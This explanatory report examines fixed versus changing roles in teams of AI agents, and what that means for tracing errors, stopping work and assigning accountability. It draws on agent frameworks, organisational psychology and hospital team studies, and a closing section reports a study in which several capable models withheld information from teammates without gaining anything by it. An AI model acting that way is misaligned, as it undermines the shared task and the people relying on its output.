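# Fixed and Changing Roles in Teams of AI Agents, and Who Can Be Held to Account

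## What a role is in a team of AI agents, and what accountability asks of it

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps, using tools and messages. A team of agents divides a piece of work among its members. Developers build such teams because one agent often struggles to plan, carry out and check a long job alone. Many designs use job titles from human offices, such as planner, coder and reviewer. Some developers decide which agent does what before the work starts, while others let the agents, or a coordinating agent, assign the jobs as the work goes on. This choice affects both the quality of the work and accountability, which is roughly whether anyone can find the cause of an error, stop the work in time and say who must answer for the result.

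### One invoice team, arranged two ways

Suppose a company uses three agents, A, B and C, to pay its suppliers. Preparing an invoice means matching it to an order and entering the amount and the bank account. Approving it means comparing those entries with the company's supplier file. Paying it means sending the money. A human finance manager set up the team.

With fixed roles, agent A always prepares payments, B always approves them and C always makes them. Suppose $4,800 goes to a fraudster who sent an invoice in a real supplier's name with a new account number. The manager knows without opening any files that A copied the false number, B should have caught it but didn't, and C paid what B had approved.

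Now suppose the manager adds an orchestrator, an agent that divides the work and assigns it to the others, and it reassigns the three jobs for every invoice. On one invoice A prepares and B approves; on the next C prepares, A approves and B pays. The same $4,800 disappears. By Thursday all three agents have prepared, approved and paid something, so the manager needs the assignment for that invoice to learn which of them missed the false number. The problem is worse if B was busy and the orchestrator moved the approval to A halfway through. A may then have approved its own preparation, and a list drawn up at the start would still show B as the approver.

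A handoff is the point at which one agent passes work, and the duty to continue it, to another. A trace is the stored record of what each agent received, produced and did at each step. Both are now standard. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a software kit for building agent teams, includes handoffs and built-in tracing. According to OpenAI's guide, the traces contain the inputs and outputs of each model response and every tool call with its result, but some of the summary counts exclude an agent's subagents, the helpers that it starts.

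Handoffs also often go wrong. Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, sorted 944 problem reports from 21 open-source projects. The largest category was running and coordinating agents, and the most common type of problem in it was failed coordination and handoff, with 62 reports.

### The four parts of a role

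Computer scientists defined roles for software agents long before language models. In 1999 Wooldridge, Jennings and Kinny, in *A Methodology for Agent-Oriented Analysis and Design*, compared a role to an office such as prime minister and gave it responsibilities, permissions, and protocols for dealing with other roles. Their running example was a "coffee filler", which must refill an empty pot, must never let the stock of coffee run out, and may read the pot's status and change the stock figure. They also noted that a company's office of president continues to exist as different people hold it, and that one person in a small firm may hold several roles at once.

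It helps to split a role in a team of language models into four parts. The instructions describe the job to the model. The place in the workflow determines whose output the agent receives and which agent receives its output. The permissions are the tools and data the agent can use. The duty to check others covers what the agent must verify in another agent's work before that work moves on. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023), an early framework for teams of agents that write software, specifies much of this by giving each role a name, a goal, constraints and skills. For example, its Product Manager can search the web and its Engineer can run code.

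Any one part can change while the other three stay the same. The finance manager may rewrite A's instructions so that A can handle invoices in Spanish, but A still comes first, with the same tools and the same things to verify. Or the manager may move approval to after payment because suppliers complain about delays. B keeps its instructions, its access to the supplier file and the comparison it has to make, but its check can no longer stop a payment. The manager could also drop C's duty to confirm that an approval exists, and C would go on paying as before.

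Permissions can shift by accident. Rehman and colleagues cite a user of the AutoGen framework who found one agent using another agent's tools because the two shared a group configuration. If that happened in the invoice team, B's assigned role would still be approver, but B could also make payments.

The division is imperfect, since the duty to check is usually a line or two in the instructions. It still deserves separate treatment for two reasons. Software can enforce it without relying on the model; for example, the payment tool can refuse any invoice that lacks an approval. Also, after a wrong payment, the missed check matters about as much as the original mistake.

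So a statement that "the agents changed roles" leaves a lot open. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of multi-agent systems from May 2026, write the allocation of roles as

z_i = ρ(a_i), with z_i ∈ Z

where the function ρ gives each agent a_i a role z_i out of a set Z of possible roles. Rotating A, B and C among the three invoice jobs changes ρ and leaves Z alone. If the orchestrator invents a "fraud specialist" for a suspicious invoice, Z changes too. *Roles with Rails* (2026) adds a further distinction in its comparison of existing systems, namely whether such changes persist from one task to the next. A fraud specialist that stays on after its first invoice has become a standing member of the team, and the manager ought to know that it exists. Whether anyone records these changes is a separate matter again.

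### From fixed to fluid

Fixed and fluid roles are the ends of a range. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction between systems that give every agent a persona, an objective and a protocol, and open-ended simulations in which researchers observe what social structure emerges. It warns that the distinction is not absolute. For teams with a job to finish, three arrangements cover most of the range.

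| Arrangement | Who assigns the role | When it can change | What a usable record must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed roles | The developer or manager, before work starts | When a person edits the set-up | The version of the set-up in force that day |
| Per-task assembly | An orchestrator, as each task begins | Between tasks | The list of agents and roles for each task |
| Mid-task reassignment | An orchestrator or the agents themselves | At any step | The time of each change, the old and new holder, and the permissions that moved |

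The early frameworks fall at different points along this range. MetaGPT is at the fixed end, with five roles (Product Manager, Architect, Project Manager, Engineer and QA Engineer) that work in a set order. *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is close to it, with preset phases and pairs of agents, one instructing and one assisting, although an agent's role may change from phase to phase, according to *Think-on-Process* (2024). *AgentVerse* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2023) is well towards the fluid end, with a "recruiter" agent that writes expert roles for each goal and adjusts the group whenever an evaluation shows that the goal hasn't been met. CaptainAgent, introduced in *Adaptive In-conversation Team Building for Language Model Agents* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2024), falls between per-task assembly and mid-task reassignment because it builds a team for each subtask and may change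 the team after reading a report on how the subtask went.

Current products offer more than one way to organize agents. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, subagents report back to a main agent, while the members of an "agent team" share a task list, claim work from it and message one another directly. Claiming a task does not by itself change an agent's role, since the agent can pick up new work with the same permissions and duties as before.

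Qi and colleagues sort such systems into static and dynamic role allocation. They divide the dynamic systems into those that pick agents from an existing pool and more recent ones that create new agents during the run. Their dynamic class includes both systems that assemble a team for each task and systems that reassign roles during a task. That is reasonable for a survey of how agents collaborate, but accountability requires separating the two. One list of roles per invoice is enough to reconstruct a team whose roles stay fixed until the invoice is paid, but it is useless or even misleading if roles change partway through.

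None of the three arrangements guarantees that a record exists or that it is correct. Of the 944 reports that Rehman and colleagues sorted, 36 concerned roles. In 30 of these, the system failed to assign a valid role, and in the other six, the log or chat history carried the wrong role label, which can happen even when the work runs correctly. Six is a small number, but users have little reason to notice or report a wrong label, because it does no visible damage until somebody needs the log.

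A record of changes also needs an intended assignment of roles to compare against. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Efficiency Methods for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) assigns a role to every position in the team before its experiments begin, which makes it possible to count how many positions an automatic design method has reassigned. The paper contrasts this with a common practice of assigning roles from a list in whatever order the software creates the agents. A manager who inherits a team built that way can't tell which roles have changed from what was intended.

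### Three parts of accountability

People use the word "accountability" for at least three things, and a team can have one without the others.

Engineers usually use "accountability" to mean one part of it, tracing an error to its source. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, define accountability as the ability to determine whether a system complied with policy and to assign responsibility for violations. They argue that this is impossible unless the system keeps adequate evidence. An auditor needs to establish what happened, in what context, whether it broke a rule, who or what was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. One of their examples closely resembles the invoice team. Agent A delegates a task to agent B, B calls an outside service, and the service returns sensitive data. The log shows B's call but not that A initiated the task, so an investigator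 who relies only on the log will blame B.

They also show that a missing field can make a question impossible to answer, however many events the log contains. Suppose no agent may approve an invoice it prepared. If the log records who approved an invoice but not who prepared it, nobody can tell from the log whether the team obeyed the rule. A manager could work out the missing name from the team's set-up if roles were fixed, but if roles change with each invoice, the name may be impossible to recover. Better records need not slow the work much. In a test by Nian and colleagues, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

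Having a trace is different from having a person who can inspect and stop the work, because a payment can go out while even a perfect trace goes unread. In Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams*, clear roles include an agreed division of tasks between people and agents and a written description of each agent's scope, with people setting the goals and reviewing the output. To stop a particular payment, the finance manager has to know which agent is about to make it. Last week's assignment is enough if roles are fixed, but if they can change mid-task, the manager needs either the current assignment or a switch that halts every payment regardless of which agent holds the job.

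Then somebody must answer for the harm. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes the chain behind a harmful action: the developer who supplied the model, the operator who configured it, the user who made the request, the agent that took many steps, and the outside tools. No single link is obviously responsible, and the survey warns that attackers can design attacks to spread the blame as widely as possible. A fraudster who knows the invoice team reshuffles its jobs might well try to exploit that.

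Two papers disagree on whether an AI agent can be held accountable. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes a framework, intended for both human and AI delegates, in which delegating a task includes transferring authority, responsibility and accountability. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that what looks like an autonomous agent is humans acting indirectly, and that accountability does not pass to the software.

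Part of this dispute is about what "accountability" means. When agent A hands an invoice to agent B, B takes on the duty to finish processing it, and a trace should show the handoff. But B has no job to lose and no money to repay the real supplier, who is still owed $4,800. If accountability means bearing those consequences, *Asymmetric Communication* has the stronger argument. A person or company has to be accountable in that sense, and changing the agents' roles doesn't determine which one.

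### The best case for each side

Fixed roles make duties predictable. The manager can say on Monday which agent will approve invoices on Friday, test that agent on difficult cases beforehand, and give the bank credentials to C alone. Qi and colleagues credit static allocation with clear boundaries, less ambiguity and simpler coordination, and Hong and colleagues built MetaGPT on the idea that every handover should meet a set standard. But fixed roles can also make a team rigid. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) used MetaGPT as a comparison system and found that files accumulated in the locations set by the Architect's initial design, which were not always the ones the task required. Each role had worked from the previous role's output rather than from the shared task environment. An invoice team can fail the same way if A misreads an unusual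 contract and both B and C work only from A's summary.

The case for fluid roles is that they put the most suitable agent on each job. Song and colleagues argue that a fixed team must include every kind of expertise the whole task might need, and that it grows unwieldy as tasks get harder. When they compared fixed teams with teams built step by step, the adaptive teams scored higher in four of five kinds of task and matched the fixed teams in the fifth. This result is about accuracy and doesn't show how easily anyone could trace the remaining errors.

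*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026), which reports experiments on agents that choose their own roles, puts the case most strongly. It argues that assigning roles in advance copies a human limitation onto systems that lack it, because a person who changes jobs needs retraining and a language model does not. This is persuasive as a point about the model, since B can become a competent preparer as soon as its instructions change. But the paper's "zero switching cost" leaves out the rest of the role. When B takes over payments in the invoice team, somebody has to give it access to the bank account, remove C's access, decide which agent now checks B, and make sure the finance manager can see these changes.

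## Human teams: role clarity research and hospitals where staff change but positions stay

The claim that language models can change jobs without difficulty rests on a contrast with people, who find each change difficult. Psychologists and management researchers have studied unclear jobs since the 1950s, and their results only partly support this contrast. People do somewhat worse work when their jobs are unclear. But some of the most demanding human teams, in hospital emergency care, replace their members several times a day and pass leadership from one doctor to another within minutes.

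### What role clarity means and how researchers measure it

Role clarity means that employees know what their duties are, how much authority they have and what counts as doing the job well. Role ambiguity is the lack of that knowledge. In role conflict, employees know what the job demands but can't meet all the demands at once. In the invoice team, B would face ambiguity if nobody had told it whether to compare bank accounts. It would face conflict if it had orders to approve every invoice within the hour and also to wait for each supplier to confirm a new account by letter.

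Rizzo, House and Lirtzman published the standard questionnaire on role ambiguity and role conflict in 1970. It has 14 statements, six about ambiguity and eight about conflict, according to QIC-WD's *Role Stress*, a research summary for employers. Employees mark how true each statement is of their job. An adapted version in McGraw Hill's *Self Exercise* includes "I feel certain about how much authority I have", and answering "very true" lowers the ambiguity score. Another statement is about having to break a rule to carry out an assignment, and answering "very true" to it raises the conflict score. When Rizzo and colleagues analyzed managers' answers, they found that ambiguity and conflict were separate factors.

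Tubre and Collins (2000), in *Jackson and Schuler (1985) revisited*, pooled studies that compared such scores with job performance. They found a correlation of −0.21 for role ambiguity and −0.07 for role conflict, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. The correlation for ambiguity is small but not trivial. If ambiguity and performance both follow a bell curve, about 43 percent of employees with above-average ambiguity would perform better than average, against 57 percent of those with below-average ambiguity. For role conflict, the figures would be 48 and 52 percent, which is hardly a difference.

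The link between role ambiguity and performance depends a lot on who judges the performance. *A Meta-analysis and Conceptual Critique of Research on Role Ambiguity* (Jackson and Schuler, 1985), the earlier review that Tubre and Collins revisited, reported a correlation of −0.37 when employees rated themselves, −0.12 when other people rated them, and −0.10 for objective measures, though the last figure was too uncertain to rule out zero. However, the standard questionnaire may understate the link. *A meta-analysis of work demand stressors and job performance* (Gilboa, Shirom and colleagues, 2008) combined 169 samples with 35,265 employees and found that this questionnaire produces weaker correlations than other scales do. Of the seven sources of stress it compared, role ambiguity was one of the two most strongly linked to poor performance.

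These findings don't prove that unclear roles cause poor work because, as Jackson and Schuler note, most of the studies measured everything at one point in time. An unclear job may well lead to mistakes, but a manager may also give less guidance to employees who do badly, or a badly run department may produce both the confusion and the mistakes. The high figure for self-ratings suggests another problem, since an employee who feels lost will probably answer every question on the form negatively, including the one about performance.

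The surveys also don't compare fixed roles with changing ones. They measure whether employees know their responsibilities, and someone whose responsibilities change every morning can still know them. Jackson and Schuler found that ambiguity was lower in workplaces with more formal rules (−0.49) but also among employees with more autonomy (−0.39). So people can decide how to do a job and still be clear about what it is.

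### Structure and learning in self-managed teams

*Structure and Learning in Self-Managed Teams* (Bunderson and Boumgarden, 2010) tested the idea that clear roles help a team learn, though they might also slow learning if members ignore everything outside their own jobs. The study looked at self-managed production teams at a Fortune 100 high-technology company. It defined a team's structure by its specialization, formalization and hierarchy, which roughly mean how separate members' jobs are, how settled the team's rules and procedures are, and how clear it is who leads.

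Bunderson and Boumgarden proposed that members who know who does what have less to fight about and share more information. These members also feel safer admitting a mistake or asking a basic question, which is called psychological safety. All three effects should help the team learn and improve. The data largely supported this model, although the three factors interacted in a more complicated way than the researchers had expected. In a subsample of the teams, more structure was also associated with gains in productivity.

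These teams had stable tasks, and the result may not hold for teams whose work changes from day to day. It is also hard to tell which element of structure helps, because researchers often treat specialization, formalization and hierarchy as a single dimension, as *How Team Structure Can Enhance Performance* does. A single score can't separate the effect of clear jobs from the effect of having a boss. The same paper describes the wider findings on structure, learning and creativity as inconsistent. *When curiosity counts more* argues that formal rules can suppress the casual talk through which colleagues learn what the others know.

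The source of a team's structure may also matter. *The Structural Context of Team Learning*, a study of self-managed pharmaceutical research teams, found that teams with more structure of their own learned more, while teams learned less where the surrounding organization imposed more structure. The team's own structure made members feel safer, while the organization's rules limited their freedom to decide how to work.

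### How the lead changes hands in a trauma unit

The best human example of roles that are both fixed and fluid comes from a trauma center that treats more than 7,000 patients a year. Klein, Ziegert and colleagues (*Dynamic Delegation*, 2006) interviewed 33 members of its resuscitation unit and spent about 250 hours watching teams treat roughly 175 patients. A team forms when a patient arrives and lasts between 15 minutes and an hour. Its members work shifts of different lengths, and some have never met before.

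The attending, the fellow and the admitting resident can each lead the team. The attending is the most experienced surgeon. The fellow has finished the usual specialist training and is spending an extra year at the center. The admitting resident is a doctor still in training, often on a rotation of a month or two. When Klein and colleagues asked who the leader was, some people named one of these positions, some named two and most named all three. But staff expect only one person at a time to direct the treatment, which Klein and colleagues call the active leadership role. The active leader decides what the team does next, such as which injury to treat first.

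A senior doctor can hand the lead role down and take it back several times during one patient's care, which Klein and colleagues call dynamic delegation. In one of their examples, a fellow was leading the treatment of a car-accident victim who had arrived by helicopter. The attending, the senior doctor, came in a few minutes later, sat about eight feet from the bed and made notes. After the patient had moaned in pain a few times, the attending went to the bedside and took over, questioning the fellow and ordering particular tests and procedures, then returned to the chair and left the fellow in the lead again, all within minutes.

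The handover can be subtle. A resident told the researchers that the fellow or attending will simply appear at the bedside, and the resident then steps aside. Sometimes the senior doctor starts asking the patient questions, or talks more, and the rest of the team turns to them. Doctors can take over only from someone more junior, so an attending can overrule anyone and a fellow can overrule a resident. Residents therefore lead only when the fellow and attending are absent or let them lead.

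Klein and colleagues identified several things that prompt a senior doctor to step in or back off:

- Urgency, meaning how soon the patient will die or get much worse without treatment. The more urgent the case, the more likely the attending is to take over.
- Novelty, meaning how unfamiliar the injuries are, especially to the residents.
- Confidence in the junior doctor. An attending with two patients at once has to judge whether the fellow can manage one of them alone for ten minutes.
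- The senior doctor's confidence in being able to repair a junior's mistake.
- Personal style. Some attendings watch every step and others prefer to leave the room.

Despite all this, the researchers saw few quarrels or errors. They credit several features of the unit. A published manual sets out the first steps of trauma care, so a resident who takes the lead doesn't have to invent a plan. Experienced nurses watch the residents and fetch the attending when something goes wrong, even though nurses formally rank below residents. Everybody also knows that the residents will soon leave, which makes a difficult colleague easier to bear.

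In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Klein explained why strict ranks and quick changes of leader can support each other. Senior doctors are comfortable handing over the lead because they know they can take it back at any time. An attending without a clear right to step in might never let a resident lead.

Still, the study can't show that the arrangement saves lives, because Klein and colleagues didn't compare outcomes between teams or with other hospitals. They say the system may not be the best for trauma care. They had no medical training and stood about ten feet from the patient, so they could have missed errors a surgeon would have noticed. They also doubt that the arrangement would help a team that has to be creative or learn something new together. Cardiac surgery teams learning a new procedure, for example, did better when their leaders played down differences in rank.

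### Leadership that belongs to a position

Klein and colleagues call leadership in the unit "deindividualized", meaning that it belongs to a position rather than a particular person. The people they interviewed talked about what the attending usually does, and rarely about what Dr. X usually does. A nurse who has never met today's attending already knows that this person can overrule the fellow, and a fellow who loses the lead can see it as part of how the unit works rather than an insult.

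In the trauma unit, the people change with every shift and the active lead can change every few minutes, but the positions and the order of authority among them don't change. In the notation of the previous section, each shift alters ρ, the assignment of individuals to roles, while the set of roles Z stays the same. Passing the lead is more limited than freely exchanging roles, because a fellow who directs the treatment is still a fellow and the attending can end the arrangement at any time.

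An attending also remains responsible for what the fellow does, even from a chair eight feet away. One resident said that a senior doctor is "always responsible for the junior", and one attending described signing for the nurses' actions as if the attending had ordered them.

The word "deindividualized" is a slight overstatement, because two of the triggers listed above, confidence in the junior and personal style, depend on the particular people involved. A newly arrived fellow holds the same position as one the attending has trusted for months, but probably won't get to lead as often. *Nurses' Experiences of Psychological Safety in Ad Hoc Teams During Emergency Care*, an interview study, also found that individual traits and relationships affect how safe specialist nurses feel in temporary teams, so a nurse who knows who may decide may still not dare to object.

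Other temporary teams allow more movement between roles. Klein and colleagues compare the unit with earlier research on firefighters, who switch roles as a fire changes and sometimes give authority to whoever knows most about the problem, regardless of rank. This is closer to what designers of fluid agent teams have in mind. But the firefighters switch among roles that everyone already knows, and they work within an extensive formal hierarchy.

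### Strangers who fill the same small set of positions

Unlike the trauma study, *Team Scaffolds* (Valentine and Edmondson, 2015) compares a city hospital's emergency department before and after a redesign. Before the redesign, any free nurse would take a patient's chart from a counter, start the patient's care and put the chart back. Any free resident picked it up next, and then any free attending. Everyone's role was clear, but staff often didn't know who else was treating the same patient or where to find them.

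The redesign split the department into four "pods". Each pod had one attending, one or two residents and usually three nurses, with its own beds, computers and queue of patients. Staff were assigned to a pod more or less at random each shift, and because shifts overlapped, everyone in a pod could change within five hours. Valentine and Edmondson use the term "team scaffold" for a structure with a clear boundary, a small set of roles and shared responsibility for a whole task.

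| Daily average | Before the pods | After the pods |
|---|---|---|
| Time a patient spent in the department | 8.3 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Colleagues each staff member worked with | 17.1 | 12.8 |
| Patients shared with each of those colleagues | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| Patients treated | 251 | 321 |
| Nurses and doctors on duty | 75 | 81 |

Patients left about three hours sooner even though the department was treating more of them. The department's death rate was 0.11 percent before the change and 0.09 percent after, which is not a significant difference, so the shorter stays don't seem to have caused more deaths. Valentine and Edmondson link 38 percent of the improvement to staff having fewer colleagues to deal with.

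The interviews suggest why this helped. Nurses and doctors in a pod agreed on which task to do first, told each other when something was done, and asked for an explanation when it wasn't. A nurse mentioned the value of knowing "who you're accountable to that day", and an attending said, "You cannot hide from the pod." This accountability between colleagues during the work can catch a forgotten blood test before anyone has to investigate it. The boundaries between pods also caused problems. Pods competed over whose queue was shorter, and a nurse complained that people now attended to an ankle injury in their own pod while the next pod struggled with three very sick patients.

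Valentine and Edmondson write that little else changed at the time, but the pods came with standardized procedures, training for all staff and color-coded computer alerts for patients who had waited too long, so the pods themselves should not get credit for the whole three hours. The department had also performed so badly before the redesign that it had a lot of room to improve. In *When Equity Seems Unfair*, Valentine (2018) later studied temporary teams in four emergency departments and found that they coordinated effectively in only two. Valentine explained the difference by whether staff thought that those in authority could act fairly.

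The study also doesn't compare fixed roles with fluid ones, because nurses and attendings had the same roles before and after the pods were introduced. With the pods, staff could tell who was working on a patient with them at that moment. A team of agents can have fixed roles and still lack that information, for instance if ten copies of the approver share one queue and the agent that prepared an invoice can't reach the copy that is checking it.

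### What a change of role costs a person and an agent

Some of the reasons for keeping human roles stable clearly don't apply to agents. Changing roles takes several steps, and agents have a much larger advantage over people in some steps than in others.

| Step | For a person | For an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the new job | Months or years of training | New instructions, plus tests of how well it follows them |
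| Catching up on the case | Watching, asking colleagues, reading notes | Reading the trace or a summary of it |
| Getting to know colleagues | Takes many shared shifts | Little to lose, unless agents keep notes about one another |
| Giving up the old role | Can hurt a person's pride | The software has to make the agent stop |
| Moving access | Somebody hands over keys and accounts | Somebody grants and withdraws permissions |
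| Informing everyone else | Often visible in the room | Invisible unless the system announces it |

Using agents saves the most time on training, since a resident needs years to become an attending. It also removes one of the main reasons for dynamic delegation. Attendings let residents lead partly so that the residents will learn, but a language model doesn't usually get better at approving invoices with practice unless somebody stores the lessons or trains the model on them. A company may still want a cheaper model to handle routine invoices and a stronger one to take over unusual ones, but it would do this to save money.

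Reducing stress is another reason for clear roles that doesn't apply to agents. Jackson and Schuler found that role ambiguity correlated at 0.47 with tension and anxiety and at −0.46 with job satisfaction. Employers have good reason to care about that, but agents won't burn out or resign because their jobs are unclear. The psychological safety in Bunderson and Boumgarden's model doesn't apply to agents either, at least in its original form. An agent may still fail to report a problem, but probably not because it fears looking foolish in front of a surgeon.

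But ambiguity can do harm without causing stress. If nobody has told B to compare bank accounts, the false account number gets through whether or not B has feelings.

Familiarity is harder to judge. People who work together for a long time learn each other's strengths and can anticipate each other's moves, but familiarity can also make bribery easier, so some employers rotate staff. If A and B are copies of one model with no memory of past invoices, swapping them loses no familiarity. A record of test results is a rough equivalent of an attending's trust in a particular fellow. The finance manager can test B on two hundred old invoices before letting it approve new ones, whereas a hospital can't test a fellow on two hundred past emergencies in an afternoon.

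These savings support the case for fluid roles, though the pod study might seem to contradict it. The old system of charts on a counter resembles an orchestrator that gives each job to the next free agent. Valentine and Edmondson explain that queueing research favors such pools because nobody sits idle while work is waiting. The pool worked badly in the hospital partly because staff had to keep track of many colleagues and were shy about approaching senior doctors. Agents aren't shy, and software can keep track of many partners, so a shared pool might work well for them.

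But the pool also creates more handoffs between partners who haven't worked on the case together, and handoffs often caused trouble in Rehman and colleagues' bug reports. An agent that takes over an invoice halfway through has only the information in the trace or summary. If A's summary leaves out that the supplier changed its bank account last week, the new agent has no reason to check the account. An attending can at least see the patient and question the fellow before giving an order.

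Giving up a role may be harder for agents than for people. A resident who sees the attending reach for the gloves steps back, but an agent that has received no message will carry on, so two agents may both act as the approver for a while. The software therefore has to enforce the rule of one active leader at a time, and it should withdraw permission from the old agent before granting it to the new one.

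### Knowing who decides and who checks

Other reasons for stable positions have little to do with human psychology. A fellow in the trauma unit described how badly a resuscitation goes when nobody takes charge and everyone waits for someone to speak. Agents can also fail when nobody is in charge. If A and B can both decide whether to pay a disputed invoice, and A says yes while B says no, C needs a rule about whose decision counts, because the money can leave the single bank account only once.

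Checking also depends on duties that stay with a position. Attendings can leave residents alone partly because nurses are watching, and that duty passes to the next nurse at every change of shift. Nurses also have a professional conscience and will fetch the attending without being told to. Nobody should count on that from an agent. If the orchestrator moves B to another job, it has to give a named agent B's duty of comparing bank accounts. Otherwise the check disappears, and nobody notices until a supplier complains.

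Rank means less among agents than among doctors, though. An attending can overrule a fellow because the attending has more years of experience, and the nurses' checks work because, as one attending said, nurses know more than most of the residents. If A, B and C are copies of one model, making B the senior agent settles whose decision stands but adds no knowledge. B may well accept the same false account number that A accepted. B would need something A lacks, such as a stronger model, access to the supplier file or a person to ask, for its check to be as useful as an attending's.

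Agents also need better records than the trauma unit does. When an attending takes over by walking up to the bed, half a dozen people see it and can say so afterwards. Nobody is watching when one agent takes over an invoice from another. The finance manager can copy the hospital's arrangement by keeping the positions of preparer, approver and payer fixed and letting different agents fill them, but only if the trace records each time a different agent takes over a position.

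The triggers for taking back the lead carry over fairly well, because most of them concern the case and its risks. A new bank account counts as novelty, and a payment due in ten minutes counts as urgency. The manager could have the software send such invoices to a person, who then hands the routine ones back. The most useful trigger may be how confident the attending is of being able to fix a mistake. A wrong entry in the accounts is easy to correct until C sends the money, but after that the $4,800 may be gone for good. So the manager can let agents trade the preparation work freely, but should know who is in charge when an invoice reaches C.

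## Experiments that let AI agents choose their own roles

Language model agents can invent a new role for themselves with every task, whereas hospital staff move between positions that somebody defined in advance. In the largest experiment on this so far, teams did better work when their members chose their own roles. But most of that gain probably came from what the agents could read before they started. The freedom to choose a role seems to have helped one model slightly and hurt another.

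### Four ways to divide a task

In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (March 2026), Victoria Dochkina of the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology ran teams of 4 to 256 agents on invented business tasks, using eight language models. The paper reports over 25,000 runs, although its breakdown adds up to 20,810 tasks. It mainly compares four protocols, or sets of rules for who picks the roles and what each agent can see before it starts.

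Suppose 16 agents have to plan a company's move to a stricter computer security system, which is one of Dochkina's examples of a task.

- Under the Coordinator protocol, one agent reads the task and gives every agent a role and a phase of the work. The agents then all work at the same time.
- Under Sequential, the agents work one after another in a fixed order. The first agent sees only the task, the second also sees the first agent's finished work, and the sixteenth sees fifteen finished pieces. After reading, each agent picks its own role or declines to take part.
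- Under Broadcast, all the agents announce at once which role they intend to take. They read one another's announcements, make a final choice and work at the same time.
- Under Shared, all the agents choose and work at once. They can look up which roles agents held in earlier tasks, but not what the others are choosing now.

Agents choose their own roles under every protocol except Coordinator. Sequential takes 16 model calls here and Coordinator takes 17, so extra calls can't explain a difference in quality between them. Sequential is slower, though, because each agent must wait for the one before it.

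### The scores

Dochkina had another language model judge the results. The judge gave each solution between 1 and 4 points for accuracy (s_acc), completeness (s_comp), coherence (s_coh) and actionability (s_act), which is how ready the solution is for practical use. The quality score is

Q = (s_acc + s_comp + s_coh + s_act) / 16

so it runs from 0.25 to 1. The judge also rated how relevant each solution was to the organization's mission, but that rating doesn't enter Q.

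| Protocol | What an agent knows about the others' work on this task | Pilot, 8 agents | Later test, 16 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | The role and phase it received | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Sequential | The finished work of every earlier agent | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Broadcast | The roles the others intend to take | 0.510 | – |
| Shared | Nothing | 0.503 | – |

The pilot used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, and the later test used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two columns also cover different mixes of tasks, so only comparisons within a column are fair.

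Sequential scored 0.875, or 14 points out of 16, and Coordinator scored 0.767, or about 12.3 points, so Sequential's 14 percent advantage is a little under two points. Its 44 percent advantage over Shared is larger, at about 3.6 points (11.6 against 8). Neither difference is likely to be due to chance. Sequential also beat Coordinator with two open models, DeepSeek v3.2 (0.829 against 0.738) and GLM-5 (0.800 against 0.713).

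No protocol made the agents good at the hardest tasks, such as those where a chief executive, a legal department and a finance chief all want different things. Claude's score under the Sequential protocol fell to 0.594 on these tasks.

### Choosing a role or reading finished work

Dochkina concludes that giving language models roles in advance is an "anti-pattern", a common design that does more harm than good. The 14 percent figure doesn't establish this, because Sequential differs from Coordinator in two ways. Its agents choose their roles, and they read finished work before they begin. An agent that writes the security plan's budget after reading the finished equipment list can use the real quantities. If it works at the same time as the agent making the list, it has to guess them, whether it chose the budget job or was assigned it.

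Dochkina argues that Sequential did well because completed work is better information than intentions, past roles or one agent's plan. The results of the other two protocols support that explanation. Agents also chose their roles under Broadcast and Shared, but both did much worse than Coordinator. Dochkina attributes Shared's poor result to agents duplicating one another's roles because they couldn't see what the others were doing.

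To separate the two causes, an experiment would have agents work in the same order and read the same finished work, but with assigned roles. The paper reports no such test. The closest it comes is a comparison of eight agents with free-form roles and eight with fixed roles:

| Model | Fixed roles | Free-form roles | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.574 | 0.594 | +3.5% |
| GLM-5 | 0.574 | 0.519 | −9.6% |

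Claude's score rises by about a third of a point out of 16, and GLM-5's falls by nearly one point. Dochkina gives no margin of error for either change, so Claude's gain may be due to chance.

The GLM-5 result is the best evidence that Sequential's advantage didn't come from role choice. GLM-5 did worse when it could choose its roles, yet it gained 12.2 percent from Sequential over Coordinator, almost as much as Claude's 14.1 percent. If most of the gain came from choosing roles, GLM-5 should have gained much less than Claude, or lost. The two tests used teams of different sizes, so subtracting one percentage from the other would not measure the value of information.

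The finance manager in the invoice example can therefore let B read A's finished entries and the original invoice before B starts, and keep B as the approver throughout.

### Whether strong models can be trusted to choose

Dochkina infers from the contrast between Claude and GLM-5 that models above a certain capability threshold do better when they choose their own roles, while models below it need assigned roles. To pass the threshold, a model supposedly must be able to judge its own competence, reason over many steps and follow instructions precisely.

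The idea is plausible, since an agent that misjudges its strengths will pick the wrong job. But a comparison of two models can't show that a threshold exists or where it lies. The only figure the paper gives for any of the three abilities is how often agents declined to take part, which was 8.6 percent for Claude and 0.8 percent for GLM-5. The paper also says that models below the threshold decline too often, which doesn't fit GLM-5's low rate.

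Other research suggests that general capability is a poor guide to teamwork. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative* (2026), researchers told eight models to maximize their group's revenue in a setting where they lost nothing by helping others. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17 percent of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 percent. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it. Such a model could choose a sensible role and still not pass on the information the next agent needs. Explicit protocols roughly doubled the performance of models that lacked competence, which is consistent with Dochkina's view that weaker models need more structure.

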